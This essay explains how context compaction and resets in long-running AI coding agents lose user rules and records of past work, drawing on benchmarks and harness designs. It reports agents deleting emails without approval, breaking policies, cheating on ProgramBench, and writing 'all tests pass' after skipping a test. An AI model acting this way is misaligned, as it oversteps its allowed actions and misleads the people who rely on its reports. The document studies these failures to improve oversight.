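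GLM-5.1 looks reliable when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the policy in about half of the runs that used another model's summaries. Chen concludes that the compactor, not the agent, drives the failure. The table mostly supports this, but the agent matters too, since violation rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model continued the work. If a harness uses a cheaper model for summaries, a user who knows only which model does the work can't predict whether it will follow the rules.

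Chen's summaries had a tight word limit, which makes losses more likely. When Chen varied the limit, policies survived in 88% of summaries limited to 300 words and in 23% of those limited to 15.

The link between losing a rule and breaking it is much weaker in ordinary work. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the others. Each difference could be due to chance. These results are compatible with Chen's, because every run in *Governance Decay* ended with a request to break the policy, while half of the constraints dropped in SWE-chat never came up again.

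ProgramBench also shows that an agent may break a rule that is still in its context. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in ten of them it did so before the first compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Compaction can't have caused those violations, but it can keep them out of the agent's report, because by the end of the run the agent may be working from a summary that contains neither the rule nor the command that broke it.

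### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tried telling the compactor more firmly to keep the rules, adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every constraint that should govern later responses. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so both models still lost most of the rules.

Storing the rules separately works far better than relying on the compactor to preserve them. In Wang and colleagues' method, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule to a list. The harness adds this list after every summary. In the table below, the figures without the list are averages over the compactors in the study.

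| History | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance from the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extra work takes at most about 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history. Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, restores the policy's exact words after each compaction and adds about 47 tokens. It reduced violations from 30% to zero across the seven models, and it still worked when the policy was one of 16 on the list. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was only part of the history.

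These are large gains, but both studies tested the agent almost immediately after putting the rule back. In the inbox experiment, the agent kept working for up to about 100,000 more tokens after the researchers repeated the rule, and it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A rule at the top of a fresh context is soon far back in the context as the agent works, so the measured compliance of 93% to 96% is probably a best case for a long session.

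The list can also miss rules. The extractor recorded 97% of preferences but only 88% of rules about actions, the type that includes waiting for approval. It is also told to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases, so it might have skipped Yue's instruction, which concerned one inbox and one round of suggestions. The rules in the test were easy to recognise as lasting because they began "For the rest of this session", but users often don't say that a rule is meant to last.

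The extractor also misses rules in policy documents and project files, because it doesn't read them. Chen's method needs a rule that the harness can quote, which excludes anything the user only implied. Rules can also expire, but Wang and colleagues' extractor has no step for removing them from its list. If the shop's owner later writes "you can delete the old table now", the list will still contain the rule about asking first. The agent might then ask again unnecessarily or report the approved deletion as a breach.

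Many users can get a similar effect by writing rules in a file that the harness reloads, such as CLAUDE.md. In *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, rulestack tested this over eight compactions. The main CLAUDE.md file came back after all eight, but the text of a skill that the agent had used earlier was missing after two, although Claude Code's documentation describes it as restored. Eight compactions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is enough reason for users to test the reload rather than rely on the documentation.

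After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw saved the approval rule to its memory file, MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware says the file's contents survive compaction, but this protects the rule only if the harness loads the file again. When Chen supplied a policy as a memory entry inside the conversation, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points, almost as much as for an instruction from the user. Compaction did not raise violations when the policy was in the system message, which the harness left unchanged.

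The harness can enforce the few most important rules itself. The simulated mailbox let the agent delete emails without approval, so the rule worked only if the agent remembered it and chose to follow it. A delete tool that waits for the user's confirmation prevents unapproved deletions even if the agent has forgotten the rule. If the harness also logs each confirmation, the owner can later see which deletions had approval.

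Restoring a rule does not restore the record of what the agent did without it. Suppose the shop's owner repeats "ask before deleting anything" after the agent has already dropped the old table. The agent can then recognise a breach, but it can report the earlier one only if its context still shows the deletion and the lack of approval. If the next summary contains only "old orders table removed", the agent may assume that it asked. To find out, the owner has to check whether each deletion in the transcript was approved beforehand.

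## Choosing when and how to compact

Even when a harness restores the user's rules after every boundary, the agent depends on the summary for everything else. How much the summary loses depends partly on settings that users and developers can change: how full the context gets before compaction, which model writes the summary, and whether the harness summarises old work or removes parts of it. Most experiments compare these settings by how often the agent finishes its task, which doesn't measure how well it could later account for its work.

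### Early or late

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* directly tests the timing of compaction. The researchers ran OpenCode with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce machine-learning papers, and the researchers used three of these papers. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours to train a small language model. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run, GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times and Claude Opus 4.6 five times. At the highest, none of them averaged more than two.

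Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same regardless of the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, but its ProgramBench score barely changed. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

GPT-5.3-Codex did worse in runs with about eight or more compactions, but compaction may not be the whole cause. In the runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading the same files. An agent that gets stuck for any reason keeps filling its context, which leads to more compactions.

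GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have windows of about a million tokens, so these thresholds were only 16–38% of the window. The test can't show what happens if a harness waits until 900,000 tokens. Within the tested range, though, compacting later didn't lower scores, and GPT-5.4 had about two boundaries at which it could lose part of the record, instead of 15.

### Which model and which method

At the 160,000-token threshold, the researchers compared ordinary summaries, written by the working model, with four alternatives. None of the four clearly changed Claude Opus 4.6's PaperBench score. The other two models were more sensitive:

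| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Summary, with old tool outputs cleared as well | About the same | About the same |
| Summary, with the full history saved to disk | About the same | About 0.24 |
| Summary, with earlier reasoning removed first | 0.43 | About the same |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The largest loss, 20 points, came from giving GPT-5.3-Codex a cheaper compactor. Claude Opus 4.6 may have worked well with the same compactor because Anthropic made both, but three models are too few to tell. Changing the compactor can also improve results. *CompactionRL* reports that GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of software bugs with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. Anyone who changes the compactor to save money should therefore test it with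 the model that will do the work.

Saving the full history to disk raised no scores, even though the summary included the file's location and the agent could open it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* argues that the agent could already recover most of what it needed from its own code and notes. The agent also has little reason to search the file for something it has forgotten, as with a forgotten rule. The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex may be partly chance, since there were only two runs per paper. Even if the saved file never helped the agent, it would be valuable to the shop's owner because it would contain the command that left out the refund test.

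### Why a stable score says little about the record

PaperBench grades the agent's code and ProgramBench runs tests on it. Neither benchmark checks whether the agent can say what it skipped or assumed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same on ProgramBench at every threshold, even though its summaries usually omitted all three of the task's rules.

Accounting for past work also makes different demands on memory. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* cites an experiment in which an agent that compacted its history scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. "What did you skip or assume?" is closer to an OOLONG-Pairs question, because a skipped step or an assumption could be anywhere in the history.

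Some loss is unavoidable when a summary has a fixed maximum size. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly tosses a coin with a tool. However good the compactor is, the summary must eventually lose some of the outcomes. The paper proposes looking up old events when they are needed, since an agent can finish a long task without keeping its whole history in the context.

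### How losses add up

A rule missing from one summary is usually missing from the next. On ProgramBench, summaries lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

A simple model of this loss assumes that every compaction keeps the same share of the remaining rules. The first summary kept 2.08 of 3, or about 69%, so the expected number missing after *t* compactions is

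3 × (1 − 0.693^t)

| Compaction | Rules missing, observed | Rules missing, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The prediction is much too pessimistic. It implies that almost none of the three rules would remain by the tenth compaction, but the real summaries still contained about one. The drop from 2.08 rules to 1.07 over nine steps means that each step kept about 93% of the remaining rules on average.

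One likely reason is that a rule becomes easier to keep once it has survived one compaction. At the first compaction, it is a sentence or two in a very long history, but by the next it may be a bullet point in a short summary that the compactor can copy. The rules that remain may also be the ones that were easier to keep from the start.

The average also combines models that lose rules at very different rates. Suppose one model keeps 95% of its rules at each compaction and another keeps 40%. After ten compactions, an average of 30% would remain, nearly all of it in the first model's summaries. The average after the first compaction is 67.5%, and assuming that rate stayed constant would give an estimate of only 2% after ten.

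The set of runs also changes along the series, because only long runs reach a tenth or thirtieth compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 loses the fewest rules and compacts least often of the three, so the later figures probably come mostly from the two GPT models. That would make the later losses look larger, so the model's error is probably greater than it appears. Because the set of runs changes, the series also doesn't show how fast any one run loses its rules. Few runs remain beyond the 28th compaction, so the last figure is the least reliable.

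The first compaction removed almost as many rules as the next nine together. A user who has time to read only one summary should probably read the first, while the original instructions are still easy to compare with it.

Assuming a constant rate of loss can also be too optimistic. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, mentioning each one once. They summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again. After one round, 91% of the decisions were still correct. This fell to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. If each round had kept 91%, 75% would have remained after three. Total compression rose with each round, from 9-fold to 31-fold, which may explain why the later rounds did more damage.

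These percentages are averages over five repetitions with one simulated conversation. Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile. The model that recalled 40% of the drug facts after 37-fold compression recalled none in another test after 5-fold compression. The exact rates are therefore less informative than the kind of mistake the model made. Every decision departed from usual practice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. When the model lost a decision, it went back to the usual choice without expressing doubt. A reader who sees three retries in the finished code has no reason to suspect that the project had agreed on seven.

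### Masking old outputs

Clearing old tool outputs, which researchers call *masking*, is an alternative to summarising. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 software bugs. Masking kept the ten most recent outputs. Summarising left the ten most recent turns unchanged and condensed older ones 21 at a time. The table shows the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per bug.

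| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |

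Masking scored about the same as summaries in four of the five rows and five points higher in the other. It also kept the agent's reasoning, its commands and the original request, so when the scores are equal, masking is the better choice for preserving the record.

The savings may be smaller today. AI companies often charge much less for text at the start of a request that matches an earlier request. Masking an old output breaks the match at that point, so the developer pays full price again for everything after it. *Context Has a Price* (2026) tested this with GLM-4.7-Flash, with repeated text at a tenth of the normal price. Masking only when it was likely to save money overall cost 12.7% less than keeping everything and 37% less than masking continuously. These figures imply that continuous masking cost about 39% more than keeping everything.

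Masking can't fully replace summaries, because the commands and reasoning keep accumulating. Agents may also lose track of their progress. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that had to itemise and reconcile amounts scored 79.0% when the harness only pruned old context. It sometimes stopped early because it no longer knew how many items it had finished. Adding a short progress summary raised the score to 91.6% and used only 3.4% more tokens. An agent that loses count might also report an unfinished job as complete.

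The outputs a harness exempts from masking also matter. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), the harness never masks the error messages of failed tool calls, so the agent can learn from them. This rule is good for the record, but it might not protect the refund test's error, because the tool call that runs the tests succeeds and the failure appears in its ordinary output.

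### Evicting selected parts

*Beyond Compaction* proposes removing whole stretches of work in a planned order. The agent marks the start and end of each stretch and labels it as either exploration (such as reading code) or action (such as editing code). For each action, the agent lists the exploration that the action relied on. When the context passes its limit, ordinary code removes the oldest completed actions first. It removes exploration only after the actions that relied on it are gone, and it never removes the user's messages.

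With a limit of 80,000 tokens, an agent running on GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks in a benchmark in one session of more than 80 million tokens. It succeeded on 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. But the tasks were independent, so forgetting the earlier ones did no harm.

A case study on the Linux kernel compared eviction with ordinary compaction on two related tasks. The agent first added a function to the kernel, then had to make its output available elsewhere. With eviction, the agent still had the relevant code in its context for the second task. With ordinary compaction, it had a description of the function but had to search the code again for the details. The study ran each method only once, and the agent using eviction later got stuck and needed a person's help.

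The order of removal makes sense for finishing a task, because an edit remains in the files after the agent has forgotten making it. But it has a serious weakness for keeping a record of the agent's work. If the agent leaves out the refund test during an action, that omission changes nothing in the files. The system also doesn't let the agent write a description when it closes an action, so the context may keep no trace of the omission either.

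The methods therefore put different parts of the shop's record at risk:

| What the agent may need later | Summary | Masking | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule about asking before deleting | Depends on the compactor | Stays | Stays |
| The command that left out the refund test | Depends on the compactor | Stays | Goes early |
| The error that explains why | Depends on the compactor | Goes | Goes |
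| A doubt about the dates, if the agent wrote one down | Depends on the compactor | Stays | Goes, unless the agent includes it in a description of its exploration |

Eviction could remove the record of the deletion that broke the owner's rule while leaving the rule itself in the agent's context. The agent might then say in good faith that it had followed the rule.

### Letting the agent choose the moment

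Compacting at a fixed token threshold can interrupt an agent in the middle of a calculation or search. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model decide when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness gives the model a checklist. The model should compact if it has settled part of the problem or is nearing an answer, and should wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must quote its own history to support its choice.

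On three sets of search questions, this raised average accuracy by 4.5 to 4.9 points over compacting at a fixed 30% of the window, depending on the model. It cost about half as much as never compacting, though for two of the three models it cost more than the fixed threshold. Without the checklist, GLM-4.7-Flash's average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold (41.5%).

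The researchers also followed a small model's answers to maths problems through 12 compactions at fixed intervals. Of the changes between right and wrong answers that followed a compaction, 40.4% were from right to wrong. Some of these might have happened anyway as the model kept working. Still, if an agent's conclusion changes after a boundary, the reader should look for new evidence that justifies the change.

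*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to compact its context, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts on the fix. Compaction leaves the original request unchanged. When the researchers ignored the trained agent's requests to compact, it solved fewer tasks.

A pause between stages is a sensible time to summarise, but a finished stage can still contain a deviation. The shop's agent might treat the import as finished once the orders are in the database, even though nobody has checked the supplier's dates. A developer could add a question to the checklist about what the agent skipped or assumed during the stage.

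### What a reward for finishing the task teaches

Developers also train models to write better summaries through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns rewards. *CompactionRL* rewards a run if the final result is correct, and the summaries written along the way share that reward. The researchers chose not to score the summaries separately because a separate score might not reflect which details are useful later. The training of GLM-5.2, an open model, already includes this method.

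With this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of software bugs, up from 59.8%. Most of the gain came from training the agent on compacted histories, which raised the rate to 64.5% even without rewarding its summaries. Rewarding the summaries also made them longer and more detailed.

Under such a reward, adding a line *x* to a summary *m* is worth

P(success | m + x) − P(success | m)

which is the change it makes to the probability of success. A line naming the function that fixes a bug has a high value. "The refund test did not run" is worth nothing if the final check doesn't cover refunds. Its value could even be negative if it leads the agent to spend its remaining steps trying to reach the payment service. Training then gives the compactor no reason to keep the line, and limited space gives it a reason to leave it out.

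The published scores fit this argument, though weakly. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from 79 software tasks on a scale from 0 to 5, comparing the model trained with compaction to one trained without it.

| What the summary should preserve or provide | Trained without compaction | *CompactionRL* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Current state | 3.28 | 3.53 | 0.25 |
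| Failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 | 0.29 |
| Help in continuing the work | 3.05 | 3.15 | 0.10 |

The records of failures improved less than those of the requirements, the current state or the next steps. However, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. The trained model can also describe failures well when they still matter. In one run, its summary described the failed attempts to write a file and how they had damaged the code, and the agent used this to repair the file. The shop agent's abandoned date rewrite is different because the agent has already restored the file.

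A reward based only on the final result is also a poor guide to which summary helped, since many later actions affect that result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a more direct signal. After each compaction, it compares the model's next-word probabilities given the summary with those given the full history. The smaller the difference, the higher the summary's reward. It also trains the agent to act with the summary as it would with the full history.

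Compared with rewarding only the final result, this raised a small model's accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on search questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software bugs. The summaries were also 38% shorter on the search questions, so a better score doesn't require a fuller record.

This reward would help preserve a rule or a doubt that changes what the agent does next, but it does little to preserve the record of a skipped step that matters only in the closing report. In the software tasks, the agent finished with a command that contained no report, so training never tested whether it could describe its work.

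*SUMONE* (2026) rewards summaries that are closer to a record. It hides part of the old history and has another model reconstruct the missing text from the summary and the remaining messages. The reward rises with the quality of the reconstruction, with a penalty for the summary's length. This encourages the compactor to keep events even if the agent no longer needs them. But most of an agent's history is tool output, so the reward could favour file contents over a brief remark about a skipped test. Hiding the agent's commands and stated assumptions more often would strengthen the incentive to preserve them.

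## Restarting in a fresh context from notes and version control

After a context reset, the agent has no summary and depends on what earlier sessions wrote in the workspace. The shop's owner can read the same files, even if the product would have hidden or encrypted a compaction summary.

### Anthropic's procedure for starting over

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how the company got Claude to build a web application over many sessions, each of which began with an empty context. The example request was to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The first session has its own prompt, which tells the agent to set up the project. It creates:

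- a script, init.sh, that starts the application
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, in which each session notes what it did
- a feature list, which expands the user's request into more than 200 features that an agent can test
- a first *commit* in git, a version control program. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files with a message describing the change.

Each entry in the feature list has a description, test steps and a field called "passes", which starts as false. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, the agent has to click it, then check that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar. Later sessions may change only the "passes" field, and their prompt strongly forbids removing or editing tests. Anthropic stores the list as JSON, a structured text format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document. Prabaker and Wilson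 (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent such edits. If the list is in git, though, a reader can find any deleted entry in the git history.

Every later session follows roughly the same steps:

1. Confirm which folder it is working in.
2. Read the progress file and the recent commit messages.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
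4. Start the application with init.sh, test its basic functions and repair anything that is broken.
5. Build the chosen feature, test it, and set "passes" to true if it works.
6. Commit the code with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

In Anthropic's sample session, the agent lists the last 20 commits in a format that prints only the first line of each message. It then starts work without seeing the rest of those messages, the changes or any older commits. If an earlier session gave its reason for a change in the second paragraph of a commit message, git still has it, but the new session probably won't read it.

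The feature list is better than a summary at recording skipped work. If the shop's list has an entry for refunds, its flag stays false until an agent changes it. But a false flag could mean that nobody has built the feature, nobody has tested it, or the test failed because the payment service was unreachable. The list also has no place for the guess about the supplier's dates, which a session would have to record in the progress file.

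### The failures behind the procedure

Anthropic designed each part of the procedure in response to a particular failure:

| Failure | What the first session prepares | What later sessions do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares the whole project finished too early | The feature list | Read the list and choose one unfinished feature |
| A session leaves bugs or undocumented, half-built work | The git repository and progress file | Read both and test the application first; commit and write notes at the end |
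| The agent marks a feature as finished too early | The feature list | Test each feature carefully before changing its flag |
| The agent spends time working out how to run the application | init.sh | Read the script at the start |

The first failure came late in projects. An agent starting a new session saw that much of the application was already there and concluded that the job was done. Without a list of what the user wanted, it could not tell what was missing. In the second failure, the agent tried to build too much at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the application to work again. Anthropic saw this second failure even when the harness used compaction.

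The feature list can introduce its own mistakes, because the first session writes hundreds of requirements from a single request. According to Prabaker and Wilson, this sometimes bound later sessions to mistaken design decisions. If the shop's first session guessed at the date format and wrote "Import supplier dates with the day first", every later session would treat that guess as the owner's request. Later sessions are not allowed to edit the list, so the entry would stay there, whereas an unsupported entry in a compaction summary often disappears at the next boundary. The owner should therefore read the list before the second session starts.

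Anthropic says the procedure worked in its own experiments but gives no success rates. It developed the method for web applications and leaves other fields, such as scientific research, for future work.

### Resets against compaction

Anthropic originally relied on resets partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't stop it, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Resets did, as long as the handoff file contained enough for the next session to continue, but they made the harness slower and more complicated.

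Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker dates the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the old resets "dead weight" and reports that newer models are better at choosing what to keep. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that improvement may come from better searching, since the later models are stronger in general.

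Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, also dropped compaction and later brought it back. Tessl (2025) reported that by November 2025 Amp had replaced compaction with a feature called Handoff. Amp's *Handoff (No More Compaction)* argues that compaction encourages long, wandering conversations in which summaries stack on top of one another. With Handoff, the user states a goal for a new conversation, such as carrying out the first phase of a plan. Amp then drafts an opening prompt with a list of relevant files, which the user can edit before sending. The rebuilt Amp, which Product Hunt's *Amp* dates to 7 May 2026, has compaction again, according to *Joy and Curiosity 85*, a newsletter by Ball, one of Amp's developers.

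Both companies based these choices on how well the agent worked, not on the record it left. Handoff selects what matters for the next task, so if the owner next asks for gift vouchers, a good draft need not mention the refund test. But the owner sees the draft and can add a line about the test.

Anthropic's later harness uses compaction instead of context resets, but its separate agents for planning, building and testing still communicate through files on disk. A user can ask for a progress file and regular commits in any harness, and will then have them whether the next version of the product uses resets or compaction.

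### Finishing the job from the files alone

Chen and colleagues also tested how well an agent that has lost its entire history can complete tasks using saved files. The agent received only the original instruction and the files as they stood at the boundary, without the summary provided in the main experiment. For comparison, it also started from the unmodified files, with the same limit on further actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed when the boundary came a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the original run.

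| Task and starting point | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding, saved files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, saved files and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, with a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

The saved files raised the success rate in coding by 18.2, 22.6 and 56.3 percentage points. The last figure is high partly because of the limit on actions. An agent that started at the last boundary without the earlier edits had to do the whole job in about a quarter of the actions, so it had little chance of succeeding.

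Adding a summary made no clear difference at the first coding boundary. The average drop of 2.7 points is less than one task out of 33, but results varied widely between compactors. The agent completed 66.7% of these tasks with no summary, 75.8% with summaries by Kimi K3, and 51.5% with summaries by Qwen 3.7 Plus. An early summary from a weak compactor may therefore be worse than none, although with so few tasks the gap could be partly due to chance.

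At the later boundaries, a summary added 14.6 and 14.2 points on average, and the agent did better with each of the twelve compactors than with no summary. Chen and colleagues suggest that a summary mainly has to supply what the files don't contain, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps. In search, where the agent leaves no files, a summary added 26 to 27 points at every boundary.

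These results probably underestimate how well a restart following Anthropic's procedure could work, because the agent had no progress file or feature list. But the coding histories were short, so a restart lost much less than it would in a job that runs for days.

The agent completed 23 of 32 coding tasks without a summary at the last context boundary, so it had not seen any of the commands that produced the existing files. It could only have guessed what the earlier session had tried or skipped.

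### What a commit leaves out

Suppose the shop's agent makes a commit at nine o'clock and then does the following:

1. It rewrites dates.py, finds that another import no longer works, and restores the old file with `git restore dates.py`.
2. It changes import_orders.py to read the supplier's dates with the day first.
3. It runs the tests with `pytest --ignore=tests/test_refunds.py`, and all the tests in that run pass.
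4. It emails the supplier to say that the old order feed will close on Friday.
5. It sets the flag for the supplier import to true and commits its work.

The owner looks at the new commit with `git show`. Shortened, the output is:

```
    Import supplier orders; all tests pass

--- a/import_orders.py
+++ b/import_orders.py
-    order_date = parse_date(row["date"])
+    order_date = parse_date(row["date"], dayfirst=True)

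--- a/feature_list.json
+++ b/feature_list.json
-    "passes": false
+    "passes": true
```

The lines beginning with a minus or a plus are the *diff*, the difference between the files in this commit and the previous one. The diff doesn't show the failed rewrite or the missing refund test, since neither changed the saved files. It also doesn't show the email or any change the agent made directly in the database, including the deletion of the old orders table, because these are outside the project.

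The guess about dates appears in the diff as `dayfirst=True`, but nothing marks it as a guess. A careful reader might still ask how the agent knew that the day came first.

An agent could preserve a failed rewrite by committing it and then undoing it with `git revert`, which adds a second commit and leaves the first in the history. If it used `git reset --hard` instead, the failed commit would disappear from the branch's log. The agent could normally still recover that commit for at least 30 days through a local list called the reflog, but a newly downloaded copy of the project doesn't include that list. Combining a branch's commits into one when merging, known as squashing, also leaves the failed attempt out of the main branch's history.

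Good coding practice can leave failed attempts out of the commit history. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) recommends that the agent commit after every meaningful piece of work, but never commit code that breaks tests which previously passed. An agent following this rule would keep the broken date rewrite out of git, so it has to record the failed attempt somewhere else.

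### Notes on what did not work

Claude Opus 4.6 kept its notes in a file called CHANGELOG.md while it worked for several days on a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends that such a progress file cover the current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed, so that later sessions don't repeat them. A sample entry lists a numerical method that couldn't handle the equations, the reason it couldn't, and the method that replaced it.

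The shop's agent could record its date rewrite in the same way and list the missing refund test under known limitations. Prabaker and Wilson describe a similar practice at Anthropic, where agents keep a timestamped log of what they tried and whether it worked.

Mishra-Sharma's setup also lets the agent edit CLAUDE.md as it learns more about the project, which is useful for technical plans but risky for the owner's rules. If the agent shortens "Ask before deleting anything" to "Be careful with deletions", every later session will follow the weaker version. The command `git log -p CLAUDE.md` shows each committed change to the file, so the owner can compare the current rule with the original.

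Models have become better at deciding what belongs in their notes. Anthropic let several Claude models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures. One note records that a wall is solid along its whole length and gives the step at which the agent confirmed this. A reader can use the step number to find the event in the transcript and check the note.

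### Commit messages and flags as claims

Git shows that the agent wrote the message "all tests pass" and the line `"passes": true`, but it doesn't check whether either is true. In the shop example, the message covers only the tests that the agent ran.

Anthropic saw Claude make this kind of claim too early. Without specific instructions, Claude tested its changes with small unit tests or direct requests to the server, and sometimes missed that a feature didn't work for someone using the site. Its testing improved greatly when Anthropic told it to operate the application in a browser, as a user would. But Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through the browser tool, and features that relied on these alerts tended to have more bugs. A flag set to true therefore doesn't record whether the feature passed a full browser test or a much weaker one.

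In a later experiment at Anthropic, a single agent built a program for making retro video games. The editor looked plausible, but the characters in the finished game appeared on screen without responding to any keys. Anthropic then used a more elaborate harness, in which a second agent, the evaluator, opened the application and tried to use it. This produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

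The evaluator was also unreliable in early runs. It found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times, and it still missed bugs in less obvious features. A flag set by a second agent is still better evidence than one set by the builder, but the owner needs to know what the second agent tested.

Even an honest report of passing tests can cover very little. For part of the cosmology project, Claude tested its program with only one set of physical parameters, so the tests could pass even if the program failed with others. Mishra-Sharma also notes that agents sometimes find excuses to stop before a long task is complete. One remedy is the Ralph loop, a script that sends the agent back to work when it claims to be done and asks whether it really is. According to Mishra-Sharma, the agent then admits that the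 work falls short and continues.

A reader can test claims about code later, which is an advantage over claims about other work. The owner can check out the ten o'clock commit, run the whole test suite and see whether the refund test passes. If the payment service is available, this shows whether the code works, but not whether the agent ran the test before it wrote the message. Only the transcript or a saved test log can show that.

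### Notes kept over many sessions

Many agents that restart also depend on notes they keep revising. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested how well different kinds of memory last. They placed facts in simulated conversations on subjects such as research papers, household budgets and software plans, then asked about them at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. Fifty sessions came to about 122,000 tokens, and some further tests ran to 200 sessions. They used simple rules to score each answer against a known correct value.

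The study compared ten memory systems. In one, the agent manages its own notes, much like a progress file, and in another it keeps a running summary. The table shows the share of facts missing from each by session 50.

| Model | Own notes | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 60% |

All four models lost fewer facts from their own notes than from summaries, the newest two by a wide margin. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost more from its summaries than the older Haiku 4.5, so newer models don't always write longer-lasting summaries. The facts were short values in conversations, such as a budget or a project decision, so the results may not carry over to an agent's notes about its own actions.

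The agents often replied without any sign that they had lost a fact. Accuracy was lower when the researchers asked for a task that depended on a remembered value, such as an email to the user's gym, than when they asked for the value directly. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete. The agent left a placeholder, omitted the value or used one that belonged to something else, and it asked the user in only a minority of cases. The study didn't run software tests, but a coding agent's closing report could hide a gap in its notes in the same way, even when the code works.

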